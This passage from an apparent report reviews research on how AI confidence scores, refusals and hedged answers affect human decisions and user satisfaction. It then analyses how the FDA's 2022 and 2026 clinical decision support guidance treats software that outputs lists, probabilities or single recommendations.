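In the first row, the person finds the same cases hard as the AI does, so they have no better answers to offer even when the confidence score correctly identifies the AI's weak ones. In the second row, the person is strong where the AI is weak, and the same score leads to five more correct decisions.

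Poelitz and colleagues use this point to explain an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which confidence scores did not improve people's decisions, because people also struggled with the cases where the AI had low confidence. It may also explain why showing uncertainty helped only modestly in the experiments by Marusich and colleagues, where people and the AI had the same information. In the first of those experiments, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions.

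In Zhang's experiments, people overrelied on the machine more when decisions were hard, and their overreliance increased with repeated use. Explanations that highlighted the features behind a recommendation reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, where people could not check the explanation. Low confidence scores may therefore appear in the cases where people are least able to reject the advice.

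In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had 23 experienced quiz players team up with AI programs in a tournament. The organisers wrote questions that were hard for people and programs in different ways, so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. On some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

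The combined teams did better than either the people or the programs alone, and in 5.5% of cases they reached a right answer that neither had proposed at first. The confidence scores contributed little to this. When people and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to choose between their answers was about as accurate as chance. For example, players who had correctly answered "nitrogen" kept their answer after one program suggested carbon at 93% confidence and another suggested nitrogen at 87%.

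Overall, the players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct suggestion and made an error by following the AI in 1.7% of cases. But when one program repeated the players' wrong answer, they missed 64.5% of those opportunities. Two advisers who agree may share a mistake, and players can't tell this from a confidence score beside each name. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

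A designer can also use the confidence score to decide whether the AI or the person answers, without showing the score to anyone. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect of such a rule on their visual puzzles, using the AI's answer whenever its top option was well ahead of the second and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when people saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. They made this estimate after the study, and nobody has yet tested the rule on new participants.

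### Whether caution drives users away

A company may worry that an assistant that admits doubt will lose customers to one that always sounds sure. The strongest evidence for this comes from *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which 599 people saw 18 questions with replies from an AI. Some saw only right and wrong answers, while others also saw two or four refusals.

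People rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. On a scale from 1 to 5, an unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 for satisfaction. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. People did not rate the AI's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused.

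Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower with two explained refusals (3.21) than with none (3.38). Two unpopular replies would lower the average by about that much on their own, so the refusals don't seem to have lowered people's opinion of the other answers.

A hedged answer probably loses less goodwill than a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. The participants also had no stake in the questions. Someone who booked a flight or took a medicine because of a wrong answer would presumably be less satisfied with it than someone who only rated it.

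Other experiments suggest that many people welcome uncertainty when it comes in a usable form. In Cohen and colleagues' study, people rated probabilities as clearer than either kind of explanation on the visual puzzles, but gave the AI's explanations the highest ratings on the logic questions. When Dreyfuss and Hoong let their loan specialists choose, 69 wanted the full probability, 45 wanted a simplified message and 35 wanted no AI. Those who chose the probability were willing to give up an average of a quarter of their bonus for it. The simplified message had led to better results on average, though.

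An AI that sounds sure can also drive users away if they see its mistakes. In the quiz tournament, one program interrupted a question about a man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately silenced the program for the rest of the game. Li and Steyvers likewise found that people's baseline trust in the overconfident AI changed more after its errors than after its right answers.

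In both cases, participants got immediate feedback. Nahar and colleagues' participants rated each reply by how it looked to them, which is closer to how people use a chatbot for questions they can't check. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether customers stopped using a product. But if users punish only the errors they notice, a company whose users rarely discover mistakes has less commercial reason to hedge, even though those users need the warning more.

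## How US medical device law treats probabilities, options and directives

Regulation can also influence which form of output a company chooses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated software as a medical device if it helps diagnose or treat disease, so a company may need clearance or approval before selling it. Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Whether a program qualifies for the exemption depends partly on whether it shows a doctor a list, a probability or a single recommendation.

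### The four criteria

According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from sensors.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
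3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition (the recommendation criterion).
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, and so not rely primarily on them (the review criterion).

Many programs count as devices because of the data they use. Software that reads mammograms, as in the Swedish screening trial, analyses images, so it would be a device in the US even if it returned only a list of possible diagnoses. The same applies to software that analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose sensor, which the FDA counts as a pattern. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the recommendation criterion whatever form its output takes. The form of the output therefore matters mainly for programs that advise professionals using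 written records, single test results and guidelines.

The statute does not mention directives, but the FDA interprets "supporting or providing recommendations" as excluding any "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". The FDA has also counted a probability as a specific output, so the exclusion covers more than instructions to do one thing. The FDA's guidance is not legally binding, but it indicates when companies can expect enforcement.

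### The 2022 preference for lists

Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), despite its title, transcribes the guidance that the FDA issued in September 2022. Under that version, a list of options, ranked or unranked, met the recommendation criterion. The criterion excluded a single course of treatment, a treatment plan for a particular patient, a specific follow-up instruction, and a risk score or probability for a specific disease. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), described the exclusion of specific outputs as new.

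The FDA justified this by citing automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems. A doctor might follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA argued that these errors are more likely when the software gives a single answer than when it gives a list, because the doctor may accept the answer without considering other information. The icing experiment with pilots supports part of this argument, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong information about where the ice was.

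The argument applies less well to probabilities. Suppose a program estimates that a breathless patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia, 20% of heart failure and 10% of a blood clot in the lung. It uses only the patient's records, the case is not urgent, and the program shows how it reached its estimates.

| What the doctor sees | What it shows about the doubt | Status under the 2022 guidance |
|---|---|---|
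| "Pneumonia" | Nothing | Device |
| "Pneumonia: 70%" | A 30% chance of something else | Device |
| "1. Pneumonia, 2. Heart failure, 3. Blood clot" | Which alternatives exist, but not how likely they are | Exempt |

The ranked list of three diagnoses would look the same whether their probabilities were 97%, 2% and 1% or 36%, 33% and 31%. Printing the percentages would have been the most informative choice, but the program might have lost its exemption, because each percentage is a probability for a specific disease. A company could therefore avoid regulation by removing the numbers that show whether a diagnosis is nearly certain or a guess.

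In an October 2022 webinar on the rule, transcribed as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), FDA officials set no minimum length for a list of options, and one said that it might have "a couple". She also thought that "do nothing", on its own, sounded like a directive. A program with a tolerance band, whose only output was that no change was needed, might therefore have counted as a device. Recommending only the most useful test would also be a specific follow-up directive, while a ranked list of several tests could be exempt.

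The FDA did not apply the rule to every instruction or score. Its examples of what was exempt included a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive a certain type of beta blocker, although such a warning leaves little choice. Under a separate policy, it also chose not to enforce device requirements for simple calculations routine in clinical practice, such as risk scores from clinical guidelines. The treatment of probabilities therefore probably mattered most for newer and more complex models.

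### Artificial lists

*What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports criticism that the 2022 rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines clearly supported one option. For example, if a guideline recommended one drug for a patient, a program that named only that drug would be a device, but one that listed two inferior drugs below it might be exempt. The longer list would make the choice seem uncertain even though the guideline was clear. In the image-labelling experiments, extra options on easy cases mostly made people less accurate.

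The FDA had some protection against padded lists. A program still had to meet the review criterion, so a doctor should have been able to see why the first drug ranked above the others. The FDA could also have argued that a list with only one serious option was meant to direct the doctor. But neither safeguard gave a developer a reason to present the single option honestly.

Developers might also respond by limiting what generative AI can do for doctors, to avoid the uncertainty and expense of device regulation. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) attributes this concern to Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA.

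### The January 2026 revision

On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised the guidance without first asking for public comment. The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the recommendation criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements, a policy regulators call enforcement discretion.

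One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Another suggests several diagnoses, or only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The table compares how the two versions of the guidance treat software that meets the other criteria, except in the last row.

| Output | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
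|---|---|---|
| List of options | Exempt | Exempt |
| One recommendation, when only one is appropriate | Device | Device, but no enforcement intended |
| One recommendation, when several are appropriate | Device | Device |
| Risk score or probability | Device, apart from the policy on simple calculators | Device, but no enforcement intended where a single score is appropriate |
| Any output for a time-critical decision | Device | Device |

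The entry for risk scores comes from an official's answer in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March 2026 town hall. Congress exempted qualifying lists from the definition of a device, and the FDA cannot change that by rewriting its guidance. A risk score is still a device, which the FDA leaves alone under enforcement discretion that a future FDA could end. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency did not change its interpretation of the statute. A company planning a product for the next ten years therefore has some reason to prefer a list to a probability.

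The new policy, however, lets a program match the number of recommendations to the uncertainty more closely than the old one did. The program can give one recommendation when there is little doubt and several when there is more, much as the robot planner KnowNo does.

The guidance does not make clear how much doubt the FDA will accept. National Law Review points out that it does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate one. The FDA also gives no figure for "highly improbable", and a single figure would not suit both meningitis and a cold, because missing meningitis does far more harm.

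The examples add to the confusion. Two doctors could reasonably choose different antibiotics for the same patient, and the FDA doesn't explain what would make only one of them appropriate. For a risk score, the phrase seems to mean that showing a single number is suitable, not that only one treatment is right, because a 12% risk of a heart attack is not a treatment option.

### Whether time-critical software is still a device

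Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion. The January 2026 revision removed most mentions of urgency from the recommendation criterion but left at least one. Two days later, National Law Review suggested that this might be an oversight. The FDA deleted the leftover wording in a second version on 29 January, calling this a minor correction to align the text with the earlier update.

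The FDA's current guidance still discusses automation bias and urgency under the review criterion, although some lawyers thought the revision went further. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes the FDA as "walking back" both factors, and so expanding the uses of software that avoid device regulation. The FDA explains in the guidance that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the professional has too little time to consider other information. Software that fails the review criterion is a device, because it has to meet all four criteria to avoid being one. Enforcement discretion doesn't cover it either, because that applies only to software that meets the review criterion.

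The FDA kept its objection to single outputs but removed the psychological reason it had given, that a single answer causes more automation bias than a list. It supports its argument about haste by citing a 2004 conference paper by Cummings on time-critical decision support.

The guidance illustrates the limits of enforcement discretion with pairs of similar programs:

| No enforcement intended | Still regulated |
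|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide an immediate response |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

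The cardiovascular pair is the clearest because only the time horizon changes. In the transplant pair, the data change too. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the slides for the March town hall, attributes the second program's status to the review criterion alone, but near real-time measurements might also count as a pattern and fail the first criterion.

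A prediction about the next 24 hours does not always require a decision within minutes. At the town hall, an FDA official said that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still meet the review criterion, which requires that the professional have enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation. The FDA has never set a number of minutes or hours, and in 2022 an official said that the time needed depends on the condition and the setting, among other things. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Clinical Decision Support Technology Implications Software* noted that even software offering several options might fail the criterion if the decision was urgent.

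This uncertainty gives developers a reason to predict further ahead. At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether developers could extend a prediction window until the doctor had time to read the relevant research. A longer window could make a prediction less useful. Suppose two patients each have a 6% risk of a heart attack over the next 30 days. For one, 5 percentage points of that risk fall within the first day, and for the other the risk is about 0.2% a day. A 24-hour score would show which patient needs attention now, but a 30-day score would be the same for both.

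There is still a good case for regulating urgent advice more strictly. A doctor who has no time to check a recommendation has to rely on it, so it makes sense for someone to check the software before it goes on sale. Device status doesn't ban software from giving urgent commands, and collision-avoidance systems show that such commands can be the best form of advice when they are reliable. But this argument applies only when time is short, so it doesn't explain why a probability that a doctor has time to consider should have a weaker legal position than a list.

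### Telling the doctor what is unknown

The review criterion comes closest to requiring software to communicate uncertainty. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind a recommendation and the results of validation studies, so that a professional can judge how well the software might work for their patients. It also recommends that the output include relevant unknowns in the individual case, such as missing or unexpected data.

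A program that gives a list can fail this test. In one of the FDA's examples, a program that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies is a device because the doctor can't see the full study reports and the program doesn't identify which studies best match the patient. An official at the March town hall said a language model can pass if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its recommendations.

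None of these recommendations calls for a calibrated probability that the advice is right for the particular patient, and validation results give only averages. The recommendation criterion also discourages developers from providing such a probability. A program that lists three diagnoses and warns that a blood test is missing can be exempt. If it adds that the first diagnosis is only 40% likely, it may have to rely on the FDA's discretion.
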